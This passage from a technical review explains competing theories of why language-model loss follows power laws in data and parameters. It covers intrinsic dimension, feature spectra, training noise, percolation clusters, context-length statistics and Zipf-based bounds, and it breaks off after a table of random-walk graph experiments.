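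The argument gives only an upper limit on the loss. Bahri and colleagues proved that the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d) if the network fits every sample exactly and the network, the correct answer and the loss all change at limited rates. They estimate an exponent of 4/d for typical smooth functions. Functions with a simple structure can be easier to learn, so Sharma and Kaplan predict that the exponent for the number of parameters is α ≥ 4/d, with equality in the typical case.

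### What a new sample does to its neighbours

For a learner that copies the answer of the nearest sample, the geometry explains the factor 1/n in the rate rule of Goyal and colleagues. Each of the n samples is equally likely to be the closest to a given test item, so the newest one is the closest with probability exactly 1/n, and only then does it change the prediction for that item. When it does, the loss on the item falls on average by β times the current excess loss. One more sample therefore removes, on average, a fraction β/n of the excess.

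The loss on a single test item falls differently under this per-sample rule than under the rules for items and skills. For the memorising learner, the loss on an item drops in one step. Here, the expected loss on each item follows the same power law as the average, and in a single run the loss changes each time a sample closer to the item arrives. This happens about seven times as n grows from a million to a billion, which does not match the single plateau and drop that Wang, Yang and colleagues found for typical tokens.

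### Tests on artificial targets and on images

The theory is easiest to test when the researcher controls the dimension. In a teacher-student experiment, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network with fixed random weights. Sharma and Kaplan varied the number of inputs that affected the teacher's output from 2 to 19 and trained students of many sizes on unlimited data.

They estimated d from the activations in the last hidden layer of the trained students. For each activation vector, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds two with probability 2^−d, which is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten, so they could infer d from the distribution of the ratios.

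The estimated dimension matched 4/α almost exactly. It was usually a little smaller than the number of inputs, partly because random teachers do not depend on all their inputs in a complicated way. The gap narrowed when Sharma and Kaplan selected the most nonlinear of 5,000 teachers.

They also tested two specific predictions. If the loss is the p-th power of the error instead of its square, the exponent should be 2p/d, and in an experiment with d ≈ 7 it was. The other test used a teacher that added the outputs of two smaller teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The student can learn the two parts separately, so the exponent should depend on the larger dimension, not the total. The measured dimension was close to the sum of the two, but the exponent matched the larger one. This supports the theory, but it also shows that a correct measurement of d can give the wrong exponent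 if the task has parts that the researcher does not know about.

Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 4/d for the amount of data in teacher-student experiments with 2 to 9 inputs. They described the relationship as "less clear" on standard image collections, for both a small convolutional network and a larger modern one. Sharma and Kaplan had found good agreement for model size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but the loss did not follow a clear power law on three other image collections. The networks also overfitted the images at every size, so the exponents did not reflect limited model size alone.

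Two other experiments by Bahri and colleagues support the idea that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs. In one, they merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones, which made the task easier but did not visibly change the data exponent. In the other, they added random noise to the images, which changed the exponent strongly.

### When the size of the model is the limit

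The 4/d law for data holds when the model is large enough to use every sample, which Bahri and colleagues call the resolution-limited regime. If the model is small and the data plentiful, the parameters limit the number of pieces, so more samples no longer make the pieces finer. They only reduce the influence of chance on the weights. Bahri and colleagues call this the variance-limited regime.

In this regime the exponent is 1, whatever the data. Averages over a training set of n independent samples differ from those over the full distribution, with a variance proportional to 1/n. The trained weights therefore vary randomly around their values for unlimited data, with a variance also proportional to 1/n. If the loss is a smooth function of the weights, deviations in opposite directions cancel to first order, and the average loss increases in proportion to the variance, and so to 1/n.

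The gap between a model's loss and the loss the same model would reach with unlimited data falls as 1/n. The excess over the floor E doesn't follow this law because it also includes the loss due to the model's limited size.

Bahri and colleagues measured exponents very close to 1 in networks with about 1,000 weights, for several image datasets, architectures and loss functions. A similar argument applies to very wide networks trained on a small fixed dataset, where the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as one over the width. They confirmed this with 100 training images and layers of 64 to 11,585 neurons.

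The smoothness argument gives a reason for the expansion in powers of 1/n that Kaplan and colleagues had only assumed, although Bahri and colleagues did not prove the argument rigorously for small-batch training. The argument also counts against the Chinchilla formula at a fixed model size, because the formula's data exponent stays below 1.

### Directions learned at different speeds

Smoothness also determines the spectrum of the data, and for linear models the spectrum gives the whole learning curve. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. In a random-feature model, the features come from a layer of neurons with random, fixed weights.

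The features of real data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Each independent direction has an eigenvalue λ, the variance of the features along it, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. A direction with little variation gives the learner only a weak signal. Under gradient descent with small steps and no noise, the squared error along direction i falls as e^(−2·λ_i·T), where T is the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) of all steps so far. At a constant learning rate and batch size, T is proportional to the number of samples. The excess loss is

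x(T) = Σ w_i·e^(−2·λ_i·T)

where w_i is the part of the initial loss that comes from direction i.

This sum of exponentials has the same form as the memorising learner's, with eigenvalues in place of item frequencies. Suppose λ_i is proportional to i^−(1+s) and the target function has equal coefficients in all directions, so that w_i is proportional to λ_i. At time T, gradient descent has learned the directions with λ_i well above 1/T and has barely begun to learn those with λ_i well below it. What remains of the sum is proportional to T^(−s/(1+s)), which is Hutter's exponent again.

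A learner that extracts everything it can from its samples does better. Without noise, n samples determine n coefficients. The learner captures roughly the n strongest directions and misses the others, so the excess loss is

Σ λ_i (over i > n) ∝ n^−s

Bahri and colleagues derived this exponent for fully trained linear models, and the same exponent for the number of features. For s = 0.6, fully trained models have an exponent of 0.6, whereas gradient descent at a constant learning rate has an exponent of 0.375 on the same data, even without noise. The data exponent therefore depends on how the learner uses its samples as well as on the spectrum.

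Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a fully trained random-feature model in which both the samples and the features are limited. They first checked whether real data have the spectrum the model requires. For CIFAR-10 images and for Wikipedia text converted to vectors with GPT-2's token table, the eigenvalues fell approximately as a power of rank from about the tenth direction onwards. No gap separated informative directions from noise, so each further direction explained a little more of the variation.

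Images with 3,072 colour values can vary in at most 3,072 directions, so the power law would soon end. Unlike a random linear layer, a random layer of ReLU neurons adds new directions, and Maloney and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of these directions continued the power law. In their solution, the loss follows a power law in whichever of n and N is scarcer, and levels off when the other becomes the limit. The power law breaks down once n or N exceeds the number of hidden dimensions from which they generated the data.

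The link between smoothness and the spectrum is clearest for functions built from waves. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies up to f is proportional to f^d. The features define a measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. If the kernel has t derivatives, the strength of its waves falls at least as fast as f^−(d+t). The i-th strongest wave has a frequency proportional to i^(1/d), so its eigenvalue is at most of order i^−(1+t/d). If the spectrum reaches this limit, then s = t/d. The exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension, as in the argument from distances.

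### When the sum is a power law

*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives the exact condition for the error to follow a power law; a power-law spectrum is only a convenient assumption. Let W(x) be the part of the initial loss that comes from learnable directions with eigenvalues of at most x, and suppose that model width increases with training time T. Then, under regularity conditions, the error from directions not yet learned falls as T^−q if and only if W(x) is proportional to x^q as x approaches zero.

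After time T, the remaining error is roughly W(1/T), the weight of the directions too slow to have been learned by then. The condition has the same form as the one Schaeffer and colleagues proved for repeated attempts at problems. It concerns only the total weight of the slow directions, not the individual eigenvalues or coefficients.

A power-law spectrum in the data is therefore not enough to produce a power-law error. In one example, the eigenvalues are j^−0.8 but the squared coefficients of the target are e^−j, so almost all of the target lies in the first few directions. The largest remaining term in the sum has j proportional to T^0.56, and the error is roughly e^(−c·T^0.56) for some constant c. This falls faster than any power law, since each tenfold increase in T multiplies the logarithm of the error by about 3.6.

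A power-law loss doesn't require power-law data either. Suppose each direction has half the eigenvalue of the previous direction and 77% of the previous direction's weight in the loss, so both sequences fall exponentially. By time T, gradient descent has learned about log₂T directions, and the total weight of the remaining directions is proportional to 0.77^(log₂T), which is T^−0.38. Minniti and colleagues used the same relation between two exponential sequences to explain the frequencies of skills.

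The target may also be irregular. If only one direction in ten matters, but each of those has ten times the usual squared coefficient, the exponent is the same as for a target spread evenly over all directions.

A finite spectrum always eventually gives exponential decay, just as a finite list of items does. The table compares an infinite spectrum with one cut off after 1,000 directions. In both, λ_i = i^−2 and the target has equal coefficients in all directions.

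| Time T | Excess loss, endless spectrum | Excess loss, 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00063 | 0.000029 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00000000000005 |

The two values in the first row are still close, and with a little measurement error both curves would look like power laws up to that point.

### Noise and training schedules

The criterion describes the error from unlearned directions, but the measured loss also contains errors that training introduces. Each step uses a small batch of samples, so its gradient is partly random and pushes the weights in slightly wrong directions. Later steps correct these errors, quickly along strong directions and slowly along weak ones. Wang, Liu and Chen prove a second criterion of the same form for how long the effect of one noisy step lasts. The exponent in this second criterion depends on the spectrum but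 not on the target.

In simulations with the rapidly learned target, the loss first fell almost exponentially and then followed T^−0.75, the rate at which the effects of noise fade for that spectrum. The power law therefore came from the noise in training, not the target.

Developers can control the noise through the batch size B and the learning rate η. The noise per unit of T is inversely proportional to B/η. If the labels are noisy and B/η stays constant, noise eventually adds new errors as fast as training removes old ones, and the loss levels off above its floor. If B/η grows during training, because the batches become larger or the learning rate falls, the loss from noise can decline as a power of T. The exponent of the measured loss then depends on which declines more slowly, the loss from noise or the rest of the loss.

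For example, suppose that without label noise the excess loss falls as T^−0.4, and that the effect of a single noisy step fades as T^−1.5. If B/η grows as T^0.2, the loss from label noise falls as T^−0.2 and the measured exponent is 0.2. If B/η grows as T^0.6, the measured exponent is 0.4. The number of samples used is the sum of B/η over the time T, so it grows as T^1.2 under the first schedule and T^1.6 under the second. The data exponent β is therefore 0.17 under the first and 0.25 under the second, for the same model and the same data. A rule that assigns each sample a fixed value based on the model's state, ignoring the learning rate and batch size, cannot reproduce both curves.

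Wang, Liu and Chen tested these ideas on GPT-style language models with 124 million and 300 million parameters, using plain stochastic gradient descent. They made the same change to the ratio B/η in two ways, through the batch size and through the learning rate. The two loss curves differed when plotted against the number of steps, but nearly coincided when plotted against T.

They also fitted a formula with seven constants, derived from the linear model, to a run in which the learning rate fell in steps near the end. Without refitting, the formula predicted the loss under a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it gradually. Seven constants can fit almost any smooth curve, so this prediction is much stronger evidence than the fit. On three text collections, the fitted exponents for how the effect of noise fades were 1.02, 0.95 and 1.00. In the power-law version of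 the theory, an exponent of 1 corresponds to eigenvalues that fall as 1/i.

These tests support the separation between learning and noise, but they do not test the criterion for the power law, because nobody measured the weight of the target in the slow directions of a language model. The right measure of noise depends on the optimiser. With Muon, a newer optimiser that also adjusts the shape of each update, the curves coincided when the runs had the same B/η² instead of the same B/η.

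### One surface or many clusters

The theory of smooth surfaces and the theory of separate skills are based on different assumptions about data. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Ari Brill derives both theories from one model. The model uses ideas from percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed connections join into clusters.

Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same function gives the right answer for both, so learning about one helps with the other. Each connection exists with probability p. Connected points form clusters, and each cluster needs its own function.

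When p is well below a critical threshold, all clusters are small. At or just below the threshold, there are many separate clusters with heavy-tailed sizes, and Brill identifies these clusters with the skills of the quantization model. Above the threshold, one giant cluster contains most of the connected data, and learning means approximating a single function on a single surface, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

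Percolation theory gives the exponents at the threshold for grids of at least six dimensions. A large cluster is a branching fractal with an intrinsic dimension of 4. The share of points in clusters of size S or more is proportional to S^−0.5. Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to this share, so the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^−2. This corresponds to s = 1 in the notation of the quantization model, which gives exponents of 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data.

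The learner learns each cluster gradually. With straight pieces and a dimension of 4, the loss on one cluster falls as n^(−4/4), or 1/n. The loss from clusters that the learner has hardly seen falls more slowly, as n^−0.5, so the cluster sizes determine the data exponent. For parameters, the two exponents are equal, and the model lies at the transition between the two theories.

The predicted exponent for data, 0.5, is above the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, and Brill concludes that language models could still use data somewhat more efficiently. For parameters, the prediction depends on how the degrees of freedom are counted. It is 1 if every parameter is an independent degree of freedom, and 0.39, close to the measured 0.35, if the degrees of freedom grow only in proportion to the model's width.

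The ranking step is questionable, however, because the share S^−0.5 counts points rather than clusters, which gives large clusters more weight. The number of clusters of size S or more is proportional to S^−1.5, which would make the size of the k-th largest cluster proportional to k^(−2/3). Like word frequencies, these sizes fall too slowly for the quantization model. Brill's simulations cannot settle the matter, because he grew each cluster outwards from a starting point, which also favours large clusters and builds the k^−2 sizes into the data.

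After fitting a separate constant for each cluster, Brill found that the predictions agreed well with the results of a form of nearest-neighbour regression on these simulated clusters. A follow-up project that Brill supervised, *Investigating Neural Scaling Laws Emerging from Deep Data Structure*, placed a single cluster of dimension 4 in ordinary space so that neural networks could learn from it. Nearest-neighbour regression gave an exponent of 0.49, close to the theory's prediction of 0.5. The expected exponent for neural networks was 1, but two attempts gave about 0.7 and 0.5.

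The project then returned to the simpler teacher-student setting of Sharma and Kaplan, where it also had difficulty reproducing the 4/d law. The expected exponent appeared only for strongly nonlinear teachers and over short ranges, in one case no wider than a factor of two. Imperfect training may be the cause, since the most nonlinear teachers were also the hardest to imitate. Even so, the result suggests that the 4/d law depends on careful choices of teacher and training method.

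The percolation model also leaves p free, so it needs a reason why real data should be close to the threshold. Brill suggests that people select data sets that are worth learning from. Far below the threshold there is nothing to generalise, and far above it the giant cluster has so many dimensions that learning is extremely slow. This plausibly explains why people avoid the extremes, but it doesn't show that text lies close enough to the threshold for these exponents to apply.

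### Does text lie on a surface?

Images change smoothly when a camera moves, but text consists of discrete tokens. No sentence lies halfway between two others, and inserting the word "not" can reverse what should follow. The token-by-token distance between two texts is therefore a poor predictor of whether they have similar continuations.

Sharma and Kaplan reply that the relevant surface is inside the network. In their theory, a trained model maps each text to a vector that keeps only the features needed to predict the next token, and these vectors may form a smooth surface even though the texts do not. Researchers can check this only by measuring the vectors.

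The measurements for language give the theory little support. The theory requires a dimension of about 53 to match the parameter exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in the last layer of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. This is compatible with the inequality α ≥ 4/d but far from equality, and their method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 widens the discrepancy, because it corresponds to a dimension of only about 11.

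The measured dimension also depended on which texts they compared. Vectors from 10,000 different texts gave a dimension of at least 90, while vectors from the 1,024 tokens of a single passage gave about 7. Sharma and Kaplan conclude that a single dimension may not describe language well. Separate low-dimensional clusters, as in Brill's model, could produce this pattern, but so could many other structures.

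Placing the surface inside the network also weakens the theory as an explanation. If training creates the surface, its dimension is a result of learning and not a property of the raw data. Researchers then have to train a model and measure its vectors to predict how it scales, and the theory does not give the number of samples needed to form the surface.

### Fixed and learned features

A related objection to random-feature models is that they never learn features. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, even the data are random numbers with a suitable spectrum, yet the loss still has a power-law region and a plateau like those of language models. They infer that learning features is probably not essential to scaling laws. A power law alone is therefore no evidence that a network has learned useful representations. Feature learning may still affect the scaling of real networks, though, because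 it can change the exponent.

Bahri and colleagues found that, on real image labels, networks that learned their features had significantly larger scaling exponents than linear models with fixed features. In most of the fixed-feature models, the coefficients of the real labels varied systematically from strong to weak directions. The coefficients were roughly constant for the features of a trained network and for one well-performing set of fixed features. Training therefore changes both the spectrum and the target's position within it, the two things that Wang, Liu and Chen's criterion depends on.

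Some theorists extend the linear results to networks that learn features by assuming that the resulting changes in the spectrum do not affect the exponent. *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) derives a single data exponent for transformers, assuming that the tail of the spectrum keeps its shape throughout training. If the tail becomes steeper, the paper's formula gives a larger exponent. To predict a real network's exponent, a theory would have to derive how training changes the spectrum, but the linear models take the spectrum as given.

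In a linear model, the state of training is a list of remaining errors, one for each direction in feature space. A new sample changes the error along every direction in which it has a component. If the features are fixed, this gives a complete rule for the effect of each sample once the learning rate and batch size are known. When features change during training, a sample also changes the directions, and therefore the value of every later sample.

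## Language models that use longer context as data grow

The spectral theories depend on how much of the target lies in each direction of feature space, which nobody has measured for a language model. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the data exponent β from two measurable properties of text. They propose that a model trained on a small dataset learns to use only the last few tokens before the one it has to predict. Tokens further back usually give weaker clues, which take more text to distinguish from coincidences. As the training set grows, the model can use more of the preceding text, called the context, and its loss falls.

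### From two exponents to a third

Suppose an ideal predictor sees only the ℓ tokens before the one it has to predict. Its average loss is the conditional entropy H_ℓ. Longer contexts lower this loss, and with unlimited context it reaches the floor E. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law:

H_ℓ − E ∝ ℓ^−γ

The other property is how strongly tokens at distance ℓ are related. Suppose that "doctor" and "hospital" each make up one token in a thousand. By chance, "hospital" would come exactly 20 tokens after "doctor" at one position in a million. If it does so at three positions in a million, the correlation for this pair is the difference, two in a million. The correlations for all pairs of tokens at distance 20 form a table. Its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it, and the theory assumes that this value falls with distance as ℓ^−ρ.

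A training set of n tokens gives only estimates of these frequencies, with random errors proportional to n^−1/2. The correlations at distance ℓ stand out from the errors only if ℓ^−ρ is larger than a constant times n^−1/2. The longest usable context is therefore

ℓ* ∝ n^(1/(2ρ))

If the model makes nearly ideal use of the last ℓ* tokens and no use of earlier ones, its loss is about H_ℓ at ℓ = ℓ*. This gives

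L − E ∝ (ℓ*)^−γ ∝ n^(−γ/(2ρ)), so β = γ/(2ρ)

With γ = 0.325 and ρ = 0.88, ten times as much training text lets the model use a context 3.7 times as long and removes 35% of the excess loss. One more token of training text lengthens the usable context by a fraction 1/(2ρn) and lowers the excess loss by a fraction β/n. Here, the factor 1/n in Goyal and colleagues' rate rule comes from random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

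The total loss can be split by position in the context window. The first token has nothing before it and the hundredth has 99 tokens, so each ℓ has its own learning curve. According to the theory, each curve falls until n reaches a threshold proportional to ℓ^(2ρ), then levels off at H_ℓ. In a long window, most positions have more than ℓ* tokens before them, so they account for most of the average loss.

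The loss curve for each ℓ gives more detail than the total loss, but it still averages over many tokens rather than following a single test item. If predicting a particular token requires a clue 30 tokens back, the loss on that token should drop when the usable context reaches 30. Wang, Yang and colleagues observed drops of this kind, but nobody has tested whether the timing of a drop depends on how far back the clue is.

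### The mechanism in an artificial grammar

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) began this argument in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*. They generated sequences from a grammar in which a hidden symbol expands into other symbols, level by level, until only visible tokens remain. Tokens that share only a distant ancestor in the resulting tree are further apart in the sequence and more weakly correlated than tokens that share a close one.

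In one example, each level has 32 symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of eight pairs. Every additional level between two tokens and their common ancestor weakens their correlation eightfold, so detecting it takes 64 times as many training sequences. The thresholds for detecting correlations at successive levels are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million sequences. Transformers trained on such data improved in steps near these thresholds, and models with a shorter context window stopped improving at the step corresponding to their window. Once the loss is close to its floor, each further level reduces the excess above the floor to about a quarter. Since each level takes 64 times as much data, β = 1/3.

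As in the skill hierarchy of Minniti and colleagues, the power law comes from two exponential sequences. Cagnetta and Wyart trained small character-level models on real text from Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. The correlations fell with exponent ρ ≈ 1.4 and, as expected, the training set size at which models with short windows stopped improving grew with window length ℓ as ℓ^2.8. But Cagnetta and Wyart took the learning curve's exponent from the measured losses rather than predicting it, which would also have required γ.

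### Tests on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and counted pairs of tokens at each distance to obtain ρ. On WikiText, the correlations followed one power law at short distances and another at long distances. Cagnetta and colleagues used the one for distances up to 32 tokens, the range relevant to their training sets.

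Counting can't give γ, because almost every long context occurs only once. The estimate therefore comes from the losses of trained models, which cannot be lower than H_ℓ. At short contexts, these losses stopped falling as the training set grew, so they were presumably close to H_ℓ. The fit for TinyStories used contexts of 1 to 16 tokens, but the fit for WikiText relied on only three points. GPT-2-style transformers with two ways of encoding position gave consistent values of γ. LLaMA-style transformers, Mamba (a network that is not a transformer) and infini-gram (a program that looks up matching passages in the training text) also gave consistent values on TinyStories.

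To measure β directly, they trained a new model for each amount of text. The models were GPT-2-style with about 98 million parameters, but on WikiText they went up to 600 million to check whether a larger model lowered the loss. They also tuned the number of passes through the text, which was at least eight in every run, so n counts the distinct tokens in the text and not the tokens processed.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
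|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent ρ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed β, 5 smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed β, 8 smallest | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed β, 12 smallest | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

The agreement is good, especially since the predicted β has no adjustable constants. On TinyStories, however, the observed exponent decreases as the fit includes larger training sets, and with twelve points its interval barely overlaps the predicted one. The two predictions also differ by only about 1.5 times their combined error, and two datasets are too few to show that β varies with γ and ρ across different kinds of text.

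The learning curves for separate context lengths give a more detailed test. The theory predicts that all the curves will line up if the loss at context length ℓ is multiplied by ℓ^γ and the amount of data n is divided by ℓ^(2ρ). On TinyStories, for example, the curve for 40 tokens of context should have the same shape as the curve for 10 tokens, at 0.64 times the loss and 11.5 times the data. For the GPT-2-style models, the rescaled curves lined up on both collections. The match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues set ρ to values outside its margin of error.

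The LLaMA-style model was an exception. Its curves on TinyStories coincided best when ρ was between 0.6 and 0.7, which would imply β ≈ 0.25, yet its total loss was still compatible with the predicted 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

They fitted both γ and β to the loss itself, without subtracting a floor, which makes both exponents too small. At any given loss, this omission shrinks both by the same factor, so β = γ/(2ρ) can still hold between the fitted values if the fits cover similar losses. But neither prediction can be compared with the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, which describes the excess loss. A floor could also explain the downward drift on TinyStories.

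### Conditions for the formula

The derivation assumes that a model learns to use tokens within its usable context faster than that context grows. Suppose the loss from poor use of a given context falls as n^−δ once the context becomes usable. The data exponent β is then the smaller of δ and γ/(2ρ). If δ is smaller, the model can detect distant clues long before it learns to use nearby ones well, and β no longer depends only on the properties of the text.

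For contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss well beyond the threshold where each context length became usable. In every case, the loss approached its limit with an exponent δ above 0.185, as the theory requires. They did not know the limits, so they chose the values that made the curves straightest on logarithmic axes, and the individual values of δ are therefore uncertain. They expect the condition to fail for shallow networks and for linear models with fixed features, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with ℓ.

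The formula also requires that only the amount of text limits the loss. A small model, a short context window or too little training would each add a limit that the formula leaves out.

Networks can learn without detecting correlations between pairs of tokens. In the parity tasks of Michaud and colleagues, no single relevant bit correlates with the answer, but networks still learned to combine three of them. Cagnetta and colleagues mention that convolutional networks can learn some artificial grammars from less data than the pair correlations suggest. They therefore leave open whether another architecture could achieve a larger exponent on real text.

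### Longer contexts and larger models

In these experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. If the growth measured on TinyStories continued, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues consider it an open question whether the theory holds at that scale.

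*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) studied longer contexts with four trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the loss was still falling at a context of about 10,000 characters, but much more slowly than the trend at short contexts would suggest. On poetry, it seemed to level off. During one model's training, the loss after short contexts soon came close to its final value, while the loss after long contexts improved much more slowly. This order agrees with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, although the experiment varied the length of training, not the amount of text available.

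The correlations at long distances are harder to reconcile with the formula. Scheibner and colleagues measured the mutual information between characters in web text, which is how much knowing one character helps predict another at a given distance. At large distances it fell only as distance to the power −0.12. For weakly related characters, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so this corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.06. The usable context would then grow as n^8, faster than the training set. Random error in the correlations therefore can't be what limits the model at such distances, and the speed of learning within the usable context probably matters more. The slow decline may also reflect differences between whole documents, such as subject or style, rather than clues at particular distances.

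### From Zipf's law to a limit on the data exponent

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues takes the fall in entropy as given. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, tries to derive it from word frequencies in a chain of theorems. The two intermediate laws concern vocabulary and entropy:

- Heaps' law: the number of distinct words in a text of n tokens grows as n^κ, with κ below 1. If κ = 0.8, a text ten times as long has 6.3 times as many distinct words.
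- Hilberg's hypothesis: the total entropy of n tokens is E·n + A·n^κ, where A is a constant. The second term is the information that a reader acquires about the text as a whole and can use to predict the rest. Differentiating shows that the excess entropy of the next token falls as n^−(1−κ), so γ = 1 − κ.

Wolfgang Hilberg proposed the hypothesis in 1990 after re-examining Claude Shannon's experiments from around 1950, in which people guessed the next letter of a text. Shannon thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 characters, but Hilberg thought it kept falling as one over the square root of the context length, which means κ = 0.5 and a floor of zero. *L²M* (2025) distinguishes this strict hypothesis from a relaxed one that allows a positive floor and requires only that the information shared by the two halves of a text grow as a power of the text's length.

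Dębowski assumes that word frequencies are proportional to k^(−1/κ), where k is a word's rank. Heaps' law follows by the same reasoning as for Hutter's memorising learner, because about n^κ words have frequencies above 1/n. Dębowski's upper bound on the rate of new words assumes that words are drawn independently. The lower bound allows some dependence, if one occurrence of a word does not make another too likely. Real words come in bursts, which weakens the lower bound. The assumption about frequencies also excludes those exactly proportional to 1/k, because κ must be below 1.

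The step from vocabulary to entropy needs a stronger assumption. Dębowski uses a Santa Fe process, an artificial text in which each token gives a fact's number and truth value, such as "fact 17 is true". The numbers follow Zipf's law with an exponent above 1, and each fact keeps the same truth value throughout. Only the first mention of a fact therefore adds new information, so the extra entropy grows with the number of distinct facts. Hutter's memorising learner learns from the same kind of data. The theorem allows more general processes, but each new fact must still add a minimum amount of information that earlier facts do not reveal, so a learner has little scope to generalise by inferring new facts from old ones.

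The last theorem applies to any source of text that satisfies a lower bound of Hilberg's type. No predictor that has seen only n tokens can remove uncertainty that those tokens leave open, so its excess loss is at least a constant times n^−(1−κ). It follows that

β ≤ 1 − κ

Here the loss is the worst average loss over all later stretches of text. Dębowski also uses entropy to model the limit on computation, and considers this part of the argument fragile. The theorem doesn't show that a network reaches the limit, so the argument from Zipf's law bounds β without determining its value.

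With γ = 1 − κ, the bound becomes β ≤ γ. The formula β = γ/(2ρ) satisfies this bound when ρ is at least 0.5, which is also the condition for the usable context to grow no faster than the training set. Both collections in the experiments meet this condition. Dębowski points out that his last step needs no assumption about correlations. Correlations matter in the other theory because it describes how a particular kind of learner approaches the limit.

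For real text, the bound depends on κ, whose value is uncertain. Dębowski cites an estimate of 0.8, which researchers obtained by compressing collections of billions of tokens. This gives β ≤ 0.2, which allows the exponent of 0.095 from Kaplan and colleagues but not the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, which requires κ ≤ 0.63. A compression program is not an ideal predictor, so the conflict may come from the estimate of κ rather than the theorem.

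### Are the language statistics power laws?

In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) tested how entropy grows with sequence length by counting repeated character sequences in 400 samples of human-written text, mostly novels. A power law tended to fit the shorter texts better, but as texts got longer, a power of the logarithm of sequence length increasingly fitted better. If Hilberg's extra term grew in this way, γ would drift upwards towards 1. The measurements used variants of entropy that give common sequences more weight, so they do not test Hilberg's hypothesis directly. Tanaka-Ishii also considers it unsettled whether the floor is above zero.

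*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) offers a possible origin for these statistics. The model is a grammar whose rules have random weights. If the weights vary widely enough, a small share of the rules accounts for most of the text, and the number of distinct rules in use grows more slowly than the text. Zipf's law and Heaps' law then follow approximately, with exponents that change slowly with scale. To explain the effect of context, De Giuli supposes that each document has its own version of the grammar. Each newly used rule gives information about that version, and new rules become rarer as the document continues, so further context helps less and less.

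De Giuli fitted this theory, with a floor, to the curves of Scheibner and colleagues. The excess entropy fell with exponents between 0.64 and 0.91, two to three times the values of γ that Cagnetta and colleagues found without a floor. With ρ = 0.9, these exponents would give β between 0.36 and 0.51, but nobody has measured both properties on the same text over these longer distances. De Giuli also made some adjustments by hand. The fits implied about 50 to 140 hidden symbols in the grammar, whereas word frequencies implied about 10,000. De Giuli could reconcile these estimates only by changing a factor that the theory leaves undetermined.

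The random grammar replaces the assumption of power laws in text with an assumption about the spread of rule weights. Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data, since Barkeshli and colleagues also found scaling laws in transformers trained on data without power-law correlations.

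## Power laws from data that contain none

Most of these explanations derive the exponent from a property of the data, such as the frequencies of skills, the spectrum or the decline of correlations with distance. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss still follows a power law when the data have no such property. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere go further, arguing that the exponents of large language models come from the mathematics of the network and its training. If so, better data can lower the loss curve but not make it steeper.

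### Random walks on a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges connecting some pairs. A random walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. Barkeshli and colleagues treated each node as a token, generated walks of 50 nodes and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. Their main graph has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges. Every pair of nodes was equally likely to be connected, so most nodes have a similar number of neighbours, about 13 on average. Guessing uniformly among all the nodes gives a loss of 9.0 nats, and predicting with the walk's true probabilities gives about 2.6.

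Walks on this graph visit the nodes about equally often, the correlation between two positions in a walk falls exponentially with the distance between them, and the graph's spectrum has no power-law tail. Even so, the excess loss followed a power law, with mean exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The table compares this graph with the others. Its last column gives the squared error of an exponential fit divided by that of a power-law fit, for loss against data.

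| Graph | α | β | Advantage over exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 | 58 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 | 24 |
| The same, unequal probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 | 41 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 nodes, 49,131 edges | 0.82 | 0.74 | 38 |
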